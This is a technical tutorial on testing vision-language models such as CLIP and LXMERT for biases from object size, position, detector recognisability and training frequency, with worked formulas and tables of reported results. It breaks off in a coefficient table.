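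## Measuring object salience by size and position

Testers usually measure salience from the bounding boxes that many datasets already include. Unlike a language prior, which can be estimated from the sentences alone, salience depends on the photographs.

### Comparing the target with the distractor

The relative area of a box is its share of the picture. Its distance from the centre is easiest to compare across pictures as a fraction of the image's diagonal. For a box of width w and height h centred at (x, y), in a picture of width W and height H,

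$$a = \frac{wh}{WH}, \qquad d = \frac{\sqrt{(x - W/2)^2 + (y - H/2)^2}}{\sqrt{W^2 + H^2}}.$$

The distance d is 0 at the centre and 0.5 in a corner. A choice between two sentences depends on how the target, the figure in the true sentence, compares with the distractor. The tester therefore needs the differences between them:

$$\Delta_{\text{size}} = \log\frac{a_T}{a_D}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{centre}} = d_D - d_T.$$

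Both are positive when the target is the more salient of the two. Suppose a photograph of 1,000 by 800 pixels shows the man in the hat near the middle and the woman in glasses towards the right:

| | Box (pixels) | Centre of box | Relative area | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man (target) | 300 × 600 | (400, 450) | 22.5% | 0.09 |
| Woman (distractor) | 150 × 400 | (850, 450) | 7.5% | 0.28 |

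Here the size difference is log 3, or about 1.10, and the difference in distance is 0.19. Subtracting the areas instead gives 15 percentage points, the same as for a man who fills 55% of a picture and a woman who fills 40%, although he is only 1.4 times her size. The logarithm distinguishes these cases. It is best to choose between the two measures before seeing the models' scores.

The sentence names a hat as well as a man, and a model might respond to the larger garment instead of the larger person, so both are worth measuring. The areas of things with the same name in a picture should be added together. *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023) did this to find the largest and smallest kinds of object in each of 24,610 photographs. Otherwise, a near car could count as the largest object and a distant car as the smallest, and both would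 get the caption "There is a car."

### Measuring the picture that the model receives

Many versions of CLIP shrink a picture until its shorter side is 224 pixels and then keep only the central square. The photograph in the example shrinks to 280 by 224 pixels, and the crop removes 28 pixels from each side, including a sixth of the woman's box. A photograph with sides in the ratio 3:2 loses a third of its area.

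If the crop removes the target, the model never receives it, and its failure looks like a bias towards the centre. If the crop removes the distractor, the item becomes too easy. The boxes therefore need the same resizing and cropping as the picture before anyone computes a or d. In the example, the man's share rises to 28.1% and the woman's to 7.8%.

Relative area has another limitation with current models. CLIP ViT-B/32 always divides its square into 49 patches, so an object's share of the picture fixes how many patches it gets. Other models use a number of patches, or tokens, that varies with the picture. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, therefore measure size as the number of visual tokens that an object spans along one side:

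$$S = \frac{m\,s}{t},$$

where m is the object's size in original pixels, s is the scale at which the model receives the picture, and t is the width of a token in pixels. One of their architectural drawings, 11,236 by 7,698 pixels, contains symbols 74 pixels wide. To fit the whole sheet into 2,500 tokens, each 32 pixels wide, the symbols have to shrink to about 13 pixels, or 0.40 of a token.

Online services shrink pictures without telling the user. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, worked out the rules for several vendors. Newer Claude models shrink pictures to at most 2,576 pixels on the long side, so a car 20 pixels wide in an 8,000 by 6,000 drone photograph arrives about 6 pixels wide. By default, the two OpenAI models they tested receive pictures at full size, but the service rejects very large ones. A tester who measures an object's size only in the original file would miss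 these differences.

### What boxes leave out

The size and position of a bounding box don't capture much of what makes an object salient. A small red coat stands out in a grey crowd, as does a sharp figure against a blurred background or a face turned towards the camera. A box also includes whatever is in front of the object, so the box around a man behind a table can be larger than the visible part of him.

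Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, used 2,001 photographs in which one object differs noticeably from similar ones nearby. Colour was at least part of the difference in 84% of them, and size in only 19%. Because these are odd-one-out scenes, the shares wouldn't hold for ordinary photographs, but they show how much a measure based on size alone can miss. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o, were poor at naming the feature that made the object stand out. That feature could still affect their answers, since a model can favour a red coat without being able to report that its colour is unusual.

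A saliency map fills some of these gaps. It is a program's estimate of how likely people are to look at each part of a picture. Recordings of where people actually look are more accurate, but they require volunteers and eye-tracking equipment. Both methods are most useful when the target and distractor have similar bounding boxes and a model still consistently favours one of them. In a benchmark where one figure is often three times the size of the other, researchers should compare the boxes first.

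Neither method measures what is salient to the model. People tend to look at the middle of a picture, partly because photographers put their subjects there, so gaze data and distance from the centre are not independent measures of salience.

### Does CLIP favour the centre?

*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* tested the effect of position on 17 CLIP-type models. Its first experiment used 418 photographs from What'sUp, a dataset that shows an object on, under, or to the left or right of a table or chair. The models only had to identify what was in the picture, not the spatial relation. They chose among the object, the furniture, both, or a wrong answer of the same length as the correct one. "Both" was always correct, and guessing would score 25%.

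The 105 photographs with the object on the furniture served as the central set, because the object's average distance from the centre was only 0.06. In the other 313, it was between 0.19 and 0.27. Every model did worse on those 313, by 17.5 to 56.0 points. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the models.

| Model | Object near the centre | Object away from the centre | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
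| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 76.7 | 17.5 |
| SigLIP (512) | 97.1 | 69.6 | 27.5 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 41.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7 | 10.5 | 55.2 |

The researchers checked every photograph after preprocessing and the objects were still visible, so cropping doesn't explain the drop. But a mug under a chair may also be in shadow, partly hidden or smaller in the picture than a mug on a chair, and mugs on furniture are probably more common in training photographs. Leaving out the "under" photographs made little difference, which rules out only some of these explanations.

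The second experiment, GRID, is stronger evidence that position itself matters. The researchers pasted each of 3,000 small pictures of animals, vehicles, clothes and food onto a larger textured background, once in the middle and once at a random place around the edge. The object and its size stay the same, so only the position differs.

The four models tested scored between 2.1 and 4.5 percentage points lower when the smallest objects were at the edge of a seven-by-seven grid. OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, for example, fell from 30.5% to 26.0%. With 3,000 pictures in each position, chance would typically produce a difference of about one point, so position probably has an effect, but it is far smaller than the differences on What'sUp.

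There are two likely reasons for this, apart from the uncontrolled differences in What'sUp. The objects on GRID were so small that the models often failed to recognise them even in the centre, which left less room for accuracy to fall. GRID also shows one object at a time, whereas each What'sUp photograph has a large piece of furniture competing with the object. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) describes similar competition in photographs dominated by a plane, a motorcycle or a bus, where CLIP barely responded to the word "person". GRID therefore shows that position has an effect, but not how large it is when two people share a photograph.

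### Where the information is lost

*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* attributes the loss of information about objects near the edge of a picture to pooling, the step that reduces many patches to one vector. Many versions of CLIP add an extra token that gathers information from all the patches, giving each a weight called attention, and this token becomes the image vector. In the examples shown, the extra token gave most of its weight to the middle of the picture. The patches still carried information about objects near the edge, so that information was evidently lost during pooling.

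To test this, the researchers stopped the extra token from attending to itself in the last layer and shared the freed weight among the patches in proportion to their existing weights. On What'sUp, OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy away from the centre rose from 31.9% to 49.2%, which supports the claim that the patches held usable information.

This result is weaker evidence that attention to the centre causes the bias. The change multiplies the weight of every patch by the same factor, so a central patch keeps the same advantage over one at the edge. Accuracy in the centre rose too, from 62.9% to 76.2%, and on GRID the average difference between centre and edge barely changed, from 3.45 points to 3.43. A more direct test would be to shift weight from the central patches to the outer ones and check whether the difference shrinks.

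The explanation also doesn't necessarily apply to models that write answers, since many of them pass all the image patches to a language model. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) masked small regions of composite pictures to see which ones affected the output of Gemma3n and InternVL3. Both models relied on the relevant region wherever it was, which suggests that their sensitivity to position arises after the image is encoded.

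Accuracy may not be highest at the centre of the image. *CIVET* (2025) placed objects in each cell of a nine-by-nine grid. Molmo was more accurate about an object's sheen near the middle, but its errors about colour were scattered, with the most in the top right corner. A tester should therefore map accuracy across the image before reducing position to distance from the centre.

### Small text and the effect of a crop

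Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, studied size with TextVQA, whose questions ask about writing in photographs. They grouped the questions by how much of the picture the box around the answer covered. The box covered under 0.5% for 773 questions, from 0.5% to 5% for 2,411, and at least 5% for 1,186. They then repeated the test, adding a second image, which was the smallest square containing the answer, enlarged to the model's input size. The table gives percentage accuracy without and with this crop.

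| Model | Small text | Medium text | Large text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 → 55.8 | 19.6 → 52.0 | 36.3 → 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 → 69.6 | 30.6 → 61.6 | 45.3 → 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 → 70.0 | 47.7 → 65.4 | 50.7 → 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 → 70.4 | 65.1 → 75.5 | 68.6 → 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 → 75.6 | 72.8 → 81.3 | 69.2 → 71.7 |

These models are now historical, but their results still help in interpreting studies of size. Without the crop, four of the five models did better as the text got larger, while GPT-4o did best on the middle size band. A correlation coefficient assumes a straight-line relationship and could hide a peak like GPT-4o's, so it helps to plot accuracy against size as well.

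The middle band probably leads because of its questions rather than the size of its text. Cropping makes the answer fill much of the picture in all three bands, yet it widened the gap by which GPT-4o did better on medium text than on large text from 3.6 points to 9.6. With the crop, three of the older models did best on the text that was originally smallest. The questions about large text must be harder for some reason other than size, perhaps because their answers are longer. Comparing the bands without the crop therefore mixes the effect of size with differences between the questions.

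Zhang and colleagues conclude from the gains that small size causes the errors. But cropping also shows the model where to look and removes competing text. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026), which also crops pictures, acknowledges that cropping changes scale, resolution and context together. Zhang and colleagues found that most layers in the four open models gave the answer's region more attention than an average region of the same size, and about as much when the answer was wrong as when it was right. The models therefore seem to have found the text without the crop but failed to read it, though this doesn't rule out interference from the rest of the picture.

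In *HiDe*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that interference from the background is the main problem. On V\*, a benchmark of small objects in large photographs, enlarging the whole picture gave no reliable gain. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL rose steadily as they masked more of the background without enlarging anything.

Ge, Li and colleagues separated these effects in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026). They collected 2,753 failures in which one of three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered wrongly from the whole picture but correctly with a full zoom. A question can count several times because they tested it on more than one model and at several resolutions. They then tried partial versions of the zoom on each failure and, as a control, repeated each version on a random region of the same size. The table shows the percentage of failures fixed on V\* and a similar benchmark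 when the model's first view had at most half of the original pixels. The ranges cover the three models.

| What the model receives | Relevant region | Random region |
|---|---|---|
| Picture with everything outside the region masked | 23–38 | 9–15 |
| Picture plus a crop, not enlarged | 20–27 | 2–4 |
| Picture plus the same crop, enlarged | 65–74 | 1–2 |

The two crops show the same place and leave out the same background. The enlarged crop adds no detail, because Ge and colleagues made it from the shrunken picture that the model had already received. Spreading the same pixels over more tokens was therefore enough to fix many more errors. This supports the claim that size has a causal effect, although the test favours enlargement because it used only failures that a full zoom could fix.

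The result also helps explain the disagreement with Liu and colleagues. When Ge and colleagues gave the models pictures close to full resolution, removing the background and reusing existing tokens became the more important remedies. For text in heavily shrunken pictures, fixing 27–35% of the failures required detail that the shrinking had removed. BLIP-2 uses images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have about a twentieth as many pixels as a typical TextVQA photograph, so part of its large gain probably came from restoring lost detail.

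A tester who uses crops should include at least two controls: a crop of a random region, and a crop of the relevant region without enlargement. Changing one property at a time is better still. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did this for size, image quality, location and visual distractors in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), and found that each could reduce accuracy.

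### Small objects in current models

Object size still matters in the models of late 2026. Vohra and Xu asked 601 questions about small objects in large photographs, first with the whole photograph and then with an overview plus four or nine overlapping tiles. The tiles cover the entire photograph, so unlike a crop they neither show the model where to look nor remove competing objects. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

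| Model | Whole photograph | Overview and tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 |

The OpenAI figures mostly reflect rejected files. The service rejected 215 of the photographs, and GPT-6.1 Sol got 79.0% right on the rest. Lost pixels explain only part of the improvement for Claude, because tiles still added 5.3 points for Sonnet and 12.2 for Haiku on the 304 questions whose photographs reached it at full size.

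Newer models need fewer tokens for each object. On controlled images, Shi and colleagues found that objects had to be 0.76 of a token wide for Gemini 3.8 to reach 90% recall (the share of objects found) and 90% precision (the share of its reports that were correct), but 0.29 of a token wide for Gemini 4. In architectural drawings sent whole, GPT-6.1 found 97% of the symbols, Gemini 4 found 85% and Claude Opus 5.5 found 83%.

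Competition within an image affects recall independently of symbol size. When Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles into one image without shrinking the symbols, GPT-5.6's recall fell from 77% to 47%. Measuring size alone would not capture this drop, because each symbol spanned as many tokens as before.

### Harder to see, or preferred?

None of these results shows that a model chooses a sentence because it describes the larger object. Size is a confound if it predicts which sentence the model chooses, but if small targets lead to more errors of every kind, size only makes the task harder.

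A simple model of the margin separates the two:

$$m = q(a_T) + \lambda \log\frac{a_T}{a_D}.$$

The first term is the evidence from the scene, which grows as the target becomes easier to see. The second is a preference for the larger figure, with strength λ. Changing the target's size changes both terms, so a correlation between accuracy and target size can't distinguish them. Changing only the distractor's size does not change the first term.

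Suppose the man fills 10% of each of two photographs, while the woman fills 5% of the first and 20% of the second. If q is 1 and λ is 0, the margin is 1 for both photographs. If q is still 1 but λ is 2, the margin is 2.4 for the first and −0.4 for the second, where the model switches to the wrong sentence. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own.

| Target | Distractor | Size is only a difficulty | Model follows size |
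|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Smaller | usually right | right |
| Small | Smaller still | more errors | right |
| Large | Larger still | usually right | wrong |
| Small | Larger | more errors | wrong |

OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 scored 10.5% on What'sUp photographs with the object away from the centre, where guessing would score 25%. Difficulty seeing the object could only reduce the model to guessing, so it must have favoured one of the wrong options. In the example that *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* gives, CLIP chose the caption that named only the central chair. A fixed preference for short captions can't be the whole explanation, because the model scored 65.7% with the same kind of options when the object was near the centre.

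*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) used a design close to the one in the table. Its artificial scenes, taken from *CLIP Under the Microscope* (Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues, 2025), contained two to five objects, one much larger than the rest. The false caption misnamed either the large object or only a small one. OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 had an accuracy of 99.7% when the caption misnamed the large object and 76.8% when it misnamed a small one.

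They also tested a diffusion classifier, an image generator that picks the caption that best helps it remove noise from the picture. Its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 58.5%. Such a classifier adds up its errors over all pixels, so large objects count for more.

Fathi and colleagues interpret the second condition as one in which size pushes the model towards the wrong answer. But both captions name the large object correctly, so a model that attended only to that object could not tell the captions apart and would score 50%. The diffusion classifier's score is not far above that. A misnamed small object is also harder to notice, which could lower the score even without a bias towards large objects. Word order differs too, because the true caption names the large object first in one condition and last in the other. Abbasi and colleagues had found that CLIP's text network favours whatever comes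 first. Further analysis by Fathi and colleagues suggests that order matters little for the diffusion classifier, but they did not show this for OpenCLIP.

A cleaner test needs a false sentence that fits the larger figure, as "A man is wearing glasses" does when the woman in glasses stands in front. Both sentences begin with the same words, so the order in which they name things can't favour either. The tester can then form two groups of counterbalanced pairs, one in which the target is the larger figure in both photographs and one in which the distractor is. A model that relies on size alone passes every pair in the first group and none in the second, whereas independent guessing passes 25% in each.

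The targets in the two groups must be about equally large, or those in the second group will also be harder to see. The same design works for position, with the distractor nearer the centre in both photographs. A woman who appears larger in the image usually has more visible glasses too, so a difference between the groups could still come from how easily the model recognises the glasses.

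## Measuring how recognisable the named concepts are

A tester who has measured the figures also needs to measure how easy the hat and the glasses are to identify. Nikolaus and colleagues did this with a Faster R-CNN detector trained on Visual Genome, over 100,000 photographs labelled with objects, attributes and relationships.

### From detector output to a score for each item

This detector labels attributes as well as objects, with a confidence for each label. Let T be the concept that appears only in the true sentence and D the one that appears only in the false sentence. With c(b,k) for the confidence of label k in box b, the difference in recognisability is

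$$\Delta_{\text{rec}} = \max_b c(b,T) - \max_b c(b,D).$$

If the photograph contains several hats, the clearest one counts. The table uses invented confidences.

| True sentence | False sentence | Target | Distractor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man is wearing a hat | A man is wearing glasses | hat, 0.85 | glasses, 0.60 | 0.25 |
| A girl is sitting | A man is sitting | girl, 0.45 | man, 0.90 | −0.45 |
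| A woman is talking | A woman is standing | talking, no label | standing, 0.70 | undefined |

Labels for actions are probably often missing. Kim, Son and Kim (2021) report in *ViLT* that the detector most models of the time relied on had 1,600 object classes and 400 attribute classes. Nikolaus and colleagues don't say how they handled concepts outside the detector's vocabulary.

Entering zero for "talking" would make the difference −0.70, no matter how obviously the woman is talking. In the partner photograph, where "standing" is true, the difference might be +0.65. These values would be among the most extreme in the dataset, so they would strongly influence any correlation. If the model is also biased towards "standing" whatever the photograph shows, its margin will be low on the first item and high on the second, and recognisability will seem to explain an effect of the language prior.

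Leaving such items out is safer, but the results then don't cover those verbs. This matters because LXMERT's accuracy varied more between predicates than between nouns, and "talking" was one of its weaker verbs.

### Why confidence is not the same as visibility

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, 80% of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. A detector that is calibrated overall may not be calibrated for each class. At a confidence of 0.6, its "hat" labels might be correct 90% of the time and its "glasses" labels only 50%.

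Suppose "hat" always gets 0.2 more confidence than an equally visible pair of glasses. The difference in confidence is 0.2 too high when the hat sentence is true and 0.2 too low when it is false. Counterbalancing doesn't remove this error from a correlation, because a fixed preference for the hat sentence shifts the margin in the same directions. Subtracting each concept's average confidence over the whole dataset can reduce the problem, because each hat is then compared with other hats.

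Synonyms also lower the confidence. *Visual Genome* (2016) gives "man", "person" and "human" as possible names for one object. A detector that has to choose among such labels might give 0.45 to "man", 0.35 to "person" and 0.10 to "guy" for a man in plain view. *Humans Meet Models on Object Naming* (Silberer, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in Bottom-Up, a widely used detector of this type introduced in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017). Bottom-Up gave the most common human name for 73.4% of objects, but a valid name for 87.9%. Adding up the confidences of synonyms for the same box would help, except where a synonym fits both sentences, as "person" does because it describes both the man and the girl.

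Taking the maximum over the photograph can pick out the wrong object. The clearest hat may be on a shelf or a passer-by, or the detector may have mistaken a lampshade for a hat. Such errors are more likely in crowded scenes. If each box has a 1% chance of a confident false "hat", and the errors are independent, a photograph with 36 boxes has a 30% chance of at least one.

Clothing causes a further problem because its box overlaps the person wearing it. Bottom-Up gave a valid name for 76.3% of clothing items, compared with 91.7% for people. More than half of its errors on clothing came from naming the wearer, such as labelling a suit "man". Low confidence in a hat may therefore mean the detector responded to the head underneath it. This problem probably affects a bottle in someone's hand less, so comparing "wearing a hat" with "holding a bottle" could be misleading.

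If the dataset already has boxes for the hat and the glasses, as Open Images often does, the tester can avoid some of these errors by reading the confidence for the annotated box. Bottom-Up's 87.9% comes from a test of this kind, in which Silberer and colleagues marked the object in advance and used only objects whose usual name was in the detector's vocabulary. People gave a valid name 91.1% of the time. Finding objects as well as labelling them is much harder. *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018) reports that Faster R-CNN had a mean average precision of 6.72 out of 100 on Visual Genome, which has more than 17,000 categories, many of them rare.

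### Models that receive the detector's output

Several of the models that Nikolaus and colleagues tested, including LXMERT and UNITER, take as input image regions described by a detector trained on Visual Genome. If an odd shadow stops the detector from picking up a hat, the model may receive little evidence of the hat, and the recognisability score will be low for the same reason. The score then partly reflects the model's input rather than how visible the hat is.

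Knowing what reached the model helps explain LXMERT's mistakes. But a shared source of error is a problem when comparing LXMERT with CLIP, which uses no detector. The shared error can strengthen the correlation for LXMERT even if both models are equally sensitive to how visible the hat is.

Kim and colleagues designed ViLT to work without a detector, partly because a detector's fixed vocabulary limits what the model can express. ViLT divides the picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and passes them to the same network that processes the words. Its margins still correlate with detector confidence as strongly as UNITER's do (0.26 for both), so shared input cannot fully explain the correlation.

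But ViLT is not completely independent of the detector. Its training data included 5.4 million captions from Visual Genome, so both may have learnt the same concepts well. ViLT's input images also have about a quarter as many pixels as those of the detector-based models. The detector may therefore recognise a small hat that is only a few blurred pixels in ViLT's input, which would weaken the correlation.

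### Other detectors, people and the model itself

An open-vocabulary detector accepts any word as a label. Ma, Pan and Chai (2023) explain in *World-to-Words* that such detectors learn from a limited set of boxes and many captioned images, and generalise to categories without boxes. This solves the problem of missing labels, but the captions may give the detector the same language priors as the model under test. Image taggers are another option, but they list what a picture contains without showing where it is, so they can't distinguish the man's hat from one on a shelf.

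For verbs, *Detecting and Recognizing Human Object Interactions* adds a component to Faster R-CNN that scores actions, such as talking on the phone, for each person. But a score for whether *the man* is talking already assigns the action to a person, which is the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. A measure of recognition should only show whether someone in the picture is talking.

People's judgements are the most independent alternative. Silberer and colleagues used ManyNames, which has names from about 36 people for each of 25,000 objects. The share who gave the most common name is a simple measure of agreement. After unsuitable names were removed, it averaged 95.4% for animals and plants but only 65.1% for people, whom annotators might call "woman", "skier" or "person". This lower agreement does not mean that people are harder to recognise. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying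 Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (2024) notes that over 90% of the objects in the original data had more than one name.

Some of the disagreement came from people naming different objects. Of the distinct names that Silberer and colleagues had checked, about 21% referred to a different object, and only about 4% came from people failing to recognise the object. A better test for a benchmark would be to show people the annotated region and ask whether it contains a hat. This would measure recognition without penalising synonyms, but hats obvious to everyone would all get the same score unless the tester also recorded response times.

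Ratings of words are easier to obtain, but they can be inversely related to how well a model predicts those words. Ma and colleagues tested eight possible predictors of how well their models learnt words, including familiarity to people, box size and perplexity. After adjusting for the other seven, they found that the models were worse at predicting words that people find familiar. They suggest this is because wild animals and musical instruments are common in online images but not in daily life. The models also did worse on words that people rate as concrete, perhaps because a word like "hat" covers things that look very different.

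The remaining option is to test the model on the concept alone, for example by asking whether a picture contains a hat. This measures the model's own ability to recognise the concept. The tester also needs pictures without hats, because a model that always answers "yes" would otherwise get a perfect score.

In the cropped control, which is a version of this test, all seven models did better when the sentences differed in the noun than when they differed in the predicate. The gap ranged from 8 points for ViLT to 20 for UNITER. Object detectors have no labels for verbs, so they are least useful for the concepts that the models recognise least well.

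### How often the model saw the concept in training

Researchers can count the training examples for any word, including a verb. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues did this for 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They counted a training example only if its caption contained the concept and an image tagger also found it in the picture. Both checks are necessary because captions often don't match their pictures. In the five training sets, between 5% and 36% of the image-text pairs had no concept in common.

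For CLIP models, accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency f:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f.$$

If going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 adds eight percentage points, adding another eight takes 100,000. The pattern held for classification and for matching images to captions, across several model designs and training sets of 3 million to 400 million pairs.

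Udandarao and colleagues tested whether frequent concepts do better only because a large training set is more likely to contain near-copies of the test images. They removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million and trained a model on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially but still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

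These controls make a simple overlap between training and test data an unlikely explanation, but rare concepts may be harder for reasons other than their frequency. For example, the study's test set of 290 rare concepts includes the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which resemble other snakes and birds. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on this test set than on ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 classes, though the gap was smaller for larger models.

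Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found a weaker relationship. Across ImageNet classes, CLIP's accuracy depended less on how often a class appeared in the training data than the accuracy of conventionally trained classifiers did, and the correlation shrank as the training data grew. They attribute this partly to CLIP's training method, which compares only the captions in one batch at each step and so limits how much common classes can dominate.

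The two results are compatible. Udandarao and colleagues pooled 17 classification datasets and averaged accuracy over groups of concepts with similar frequencies, which removes much of the variation between individual concepts. Wen and colleagues compared single classes within one dataset. Frequency can therefore predict the average accuracy of a large group of concepts well but be a poor predictor of whether a model recognises hats better than glasses.

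Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) extend the finding to combinations of objects. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, they tested CLIP on objects that never appeared together in its training data. The frequencies of the separate objects still predicted how well it matched pictures to captions. They combined the frequencies using a geometric mean, so one rare object lowers the average sharply. They warn that performance may be less predictable on tasks that require a model to assign attributes to several objects, and the task with the hat and the glasses is one of these.

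How often concepts appear *together* also matters, according to Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. They used pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

which is positive when two words share captions more often than their separate frequencies would lead one to expect. On 200,000 generated images, CLIP was 14 points more accurate at naming an object in the 5% of pairs with the highest values than in the 5% with the lowest. Pasting a small picture of an unrelated object onto a real photograph had a similar effect, with a gap of 10 points. A man's hat may therefore be easier for a model to recognise than the same hat on someone who seldom wears one in the training captions.

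Qu and Xie report a correlation of 0.97 between this measure and accuracy on the generated images. That figure must describe averages over groups of images, since a single answer is either right or wrong. A 14-point gap between the extremes implies a correlation below 0.1 for individual images. Readers who compare the 0.97 with correlations calculated item by item would greatly overestimate the importance of co-occurrence.

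The training data of many current models are not public, but concept frequencies in open datasets can serve as an approximation, because they correlate at 0.63 to 0.97 between datasets. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) instead uses word frequencies from Google Books and finds that they are related to models' accuracy on emotions. However, books are a poor guide to what appears in models' training images.

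Frequency has a more basic limitation as a measure of recognisability, since it is the same for every photograph and so can't distinguish a clearly visible hat from one in shadow. It also can't distinguish recognition from a language prior, because a common word may be both easier for the model to recognise and more likely to appear in its preferred sentence. Qu and Xie found a bias of this kind in LLaVA, an open model built on CLIP. LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to questions about concepts that often occur together, whatever the correct answer.

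### When to hold recognition constant

A model has to recognise the hat before it can relate the hat to the man, so two models with different strengths can reach the same score. Suppose one model recognises what it needs in 90% of items and relates the things correctly in 60% of those. A second model recognises what it needs in 60% of items and relates the things correctly in 90% of those. Both ground their answers in the image for 54% of items. If they guess on the rest, both score 77% on single items.

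It makes sense to hold recognition constant when testing whether a model tracks relations. On items where both models recognise everything, the first would score 80% and the second 95%, a difference that does not show in the overall score.

The same adjustment for recognisability is wrong for testing whether a model uses the image at all. A model might ignore how objects are related and choose the sentence whose objects it detects more clearly. Its margin would follow the difference in recognisability, so adjusting for that difference would remove most of the margin, even though every choice depended on the image. Recognising a hat is one way of using the image, so the adjustment removes part of what the tester wants to detect. Withholding the image is a better test of whether the model uses it.

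Even in a study of relations, the adjustment can remove too much, since a grounded model's margin also falls when the man's hat is in shadow. The difference score makes this problem worse by combining the visibility of the target with that of the distractor. Suppose that the two vary independently and by the same amount, and that a grounded model's margin depends only on how visible the man's hat is. The margin would still have a correlation of about 0.71 with the difference score, even though the woman's glasses had no effect. It is therefore better to estimate the two effects separately:

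$$m = \alpha + b_T\,c_T + b_D\,c_D,$$

where c_T and c_D are the confidences for the target and the distractor. Both grounding and adding up detections predict a positive b_T. Only adding up detections predicts a clearly negative b_D, since it counts the woman's glasses as evidence about the man. A value near zero is harder to interpret, since random errors in the detector's confidence for the glasses also push the estimate towards zero.

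## Running the correlation checks and reading them

Once every item has a margin and a measurement for each factor, a correlation shows whether the margin grows when the true sentence has the advantage on that factor. The result depends on which scores go into the calculation, and a coefficient can look important or negligible for reasons that have little to do with the model.

### From scores to coefficients

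The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute each item's margin, from raw scores where the model provides them.
2. Subtract the distractor's size, distance from the centre and detector confidence from the target's, and the false sentence's perplexity from the true sentence's.
3. Plot the margin against each difference and compute r.
4. Resample the counterbalanced pairs to find out how much r varies by chance.

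The first step needs care because many models pass their raw scores through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities. Nikolaus and colleagues used these probabilities. A large change in the raw score barely moves a probability that is near 0 or 1. Suppose a model gives the two sentences raw scores of 1 and −2 for one photograph, and 9 and 6 for another. The raw margin is 3 both times. The probabilities are 0.73 and 0.12 for the first photograph, a margin of 0.61, but 0.9999 and 0.9975 for the second, a margin of 0.002. Visual distractors make it more likely that both sentences score high, because both then name things that are in the picture.

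For CLIP, Nikolaus and colleagues apply one softmax to the scores of both sentences, so the two resulting probabilities add up to 1. A raw margin of m then becomes a probability margin of tanh(m/2), which is 0.91 for m = 3 and 0.995 for m = 6.

A softmax never changes which sentence has the higher score, so accuracy stays the same, but r can change. Correlating ranks instead of values avoids this for CLIP, because tanh keeps the margins in the same order. It doesn't for the other models, because two photographs with equal raw margins can still get very different ranks after the softmax.

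The plot can reveal curves as well as a few extreme items that largely determine r. Last, the tester draws 1,292 pairs at random from the 1,292 in the dataset, allowing repeats, and recomputes r. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the r values form a confidence interval. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) resamples images this way, using 10,000 rounds.

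Drawing whole pairs is important because the two items in a pair are not independent. They contain the same sentences, so their perplexity differences are equal and opposite, and so is the effect of a fixed preference on their margins. In the extreme case, where the two margins in every pair are exact opposites, the dataset holds only 1,292 independent observations about perplexity instead of 2,584, and the smallest coefficient significant at the usual 5% level rises from 0.039 to 0.055. Some combinations of true and false sentence also recur in ten or more items, so for perplexity it is safer to keep all items with the same two sentences together when resampling.

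### The coefficients for seven models

Nikolaus and colleagues report the following coefficients. They seem to subtract the distances as in the second step above, so a negative coefficient for distance means the margin is larger when the target is nearer the centre.

| Model | Pair accuracy | Box size | Distance from centre | Detector confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 0.57 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
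| UNITER | 0.54 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
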